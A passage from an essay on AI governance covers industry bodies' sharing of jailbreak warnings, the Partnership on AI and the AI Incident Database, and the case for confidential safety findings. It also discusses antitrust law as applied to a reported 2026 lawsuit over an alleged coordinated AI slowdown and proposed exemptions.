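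The Forum could provide better evidence without helping attackers. For example, it could report (these numbers are invented) that members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 25 of them worked on at least one other member's model, and that members blocked 20 of those 25 within a week. Members' higher scores on the White House commitments measure disclosure, so they can't replace this evidence.

Private sharing among the Forum's six members also leaves out other developers, such as xAI, whose models could have the same weaknesses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership. A published warning is available to every developer at once. OpenAI's public admission about the Hugging Face attack, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

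### The Partnership on AI and the AI Incident Database

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work on AI policy with researchers and civil society groups. It has taken positions on some contentious subjects, such as opposing the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date. However, VentureBeat reported in 2020 that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the companies a recommendation would affect had supported, opposed or ignored it.

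When the digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies to account. It argued that ethical principles were only a first step and also needed binding safeguards. It resigned in 2020, after about a year as a member. Its letter said that it had learned from its peers but had found a shrinking role for civil society. VentureBeat attributed the departure to a lack of change among technology companies. The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, responded that the organisation worked closely with those companies to adjust their behaviour.

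Access Now's resignation can't prove that the Partnership had no effect, because companies could have changed their practices after its meetings without telling anyone. But Access Now was well placed to notice whether companies consulted people like its staff. To answer the criticism, the Partnership would need to show that its work led members to change specific practices, and records of meetings and published guidance would not be enough to show that.

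The AI Incident Database, which began as a Partnership on AI project, relies much less on companies' cooperation. Members of the public submit reports, often news articles, about harm or near misses involving AI, and editors group those that describe the same event. An engineer designing a hiring tool can look up how earlier ones went wrong, even if their makers would rather not draw attention to the failures.

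Like the OECD's incident monitor, the database depends on someone making an incident public. It could not have listed the Medicare breach while only OpenAI knew about it. Companies also have no duty to answer an entry or act on it. As with aviation reports, the number of entries can't show how common the harm is, so the database is more useful for learning what can go wrong than for measuring whether companies have become safer.

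### The companies' case for privacy

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until every affected developer has blocked it. A detailed report on which weapons questions a model answers correctly could help someone build a weapon. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum plans to share some of its tools only with trusted organisations. Companies may also tell rivals more if they know the information will stay confidential, and outside evaluators often see trade secrets. Publishing findings also carries a legal risk, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own published safety findings.

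These reasons justify withholding technical details and sometimes delaying publication, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding who tested a model, what the test covered or whether the company fixed the problem. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July and described them publicly in September, when the description could no longer help an attacker use them.

Delaying publication until a weakness is fixed is easy to defend when the fix takes a day. But some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, so a company that promises to publish after fixing them might never publish. Security researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the maker a deadline, then publish whether or not it has acted. AI evaluators could do something similar, publishing summaries that leave out the dangerous details.

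Confidentiality is a bigger problem when the evaluator depends on the company. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. These aims are usually compatible. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, and may find it awkward to criticise safeguards it helped to improve.

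The White House Accord's auditors will face further pressure because the companies hire them. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it doesn't need a developer's permission. Evaluators also depend on employees to explain what they are looking at, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals may have made those employees more guarded.

### Competition law and the slowdown lawsuit

Competition law limits what rivals can agree to do together. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means examining the effects on competition. The same law can therefore treat different kinds of safety cooperation very differently, as three hypothetical agreements show:

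| Agreement between AI companies | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about new jailbreaks | Small, because each company still decides what to sell and when |
| Require the same safety test before any release | Mixed, because customers could compare results but a small company might not be able to afford the test |
| Wait six months before releasing a more powerful model | Large, because customers would wait longer for better products |

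In September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of making the third kind of agreement. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

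The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. He and the executives agree that the danger is serious but disagree about who should be allowed to act together to address it.

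Much of the antitrust case depends on whether the companies agreed to anything. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, not just of similar behavior by rivals, and an executive can endorse an essay without promising to follow it.

The key statements can support either side. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This suggests that he saw a legal risk, but also thought some of the conversations had yet to happen. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant a joint slowdown, or safety work that OpenAI could do alone.

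Like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the case could discourage openness whatever the court decides. The executives discussed the idea in public, where critics could assess it, and those discussions gave the plaintiffs most of their evidence. If companies stop publishing such proposals, outsiders will find it harder to notice a harmful agreement.

### Exemption or guidance

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators worked on a narrow antitrust exemption earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, to make cooperation between AI companies legally safer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity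 of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves.

The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", a way for leading companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay proposed a narrow waiver for conversations. That waiver could let safety teams compare test results and near misses without worrying about a lawsuit, while an exemption for a slowdown could let a few large companies decide together when everyone gets better models, and perhaps set conditions that a start-up couldn't meet.

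Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Guidance is easier to change or withdraw than a statute as the technology develops. One expert favoured binding regulation instead, arguing that leading developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

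One of the experts cited the case of the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. If AI companies wrote a joint delay into a code of conduct, a sincere concern for safety might not make it legal.

The law does leave room for other kinds of cooperation. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The evidence so far supports him. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been sharing warnings under procedures that the Forum says comply with antitrust law, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a special exemption. Competition law is therefore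 a weak reason for developers to withhold information about jailbreaks or near misses from each other.

Antitrust law becomes a more serious obstacle when companies agree on when to release models or, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, on how to punish a company that breaks the rules. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them. Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty by setting minimum tests or waiting periods in law, since each company would then be following a public rule, not a private agreement with its rivals.
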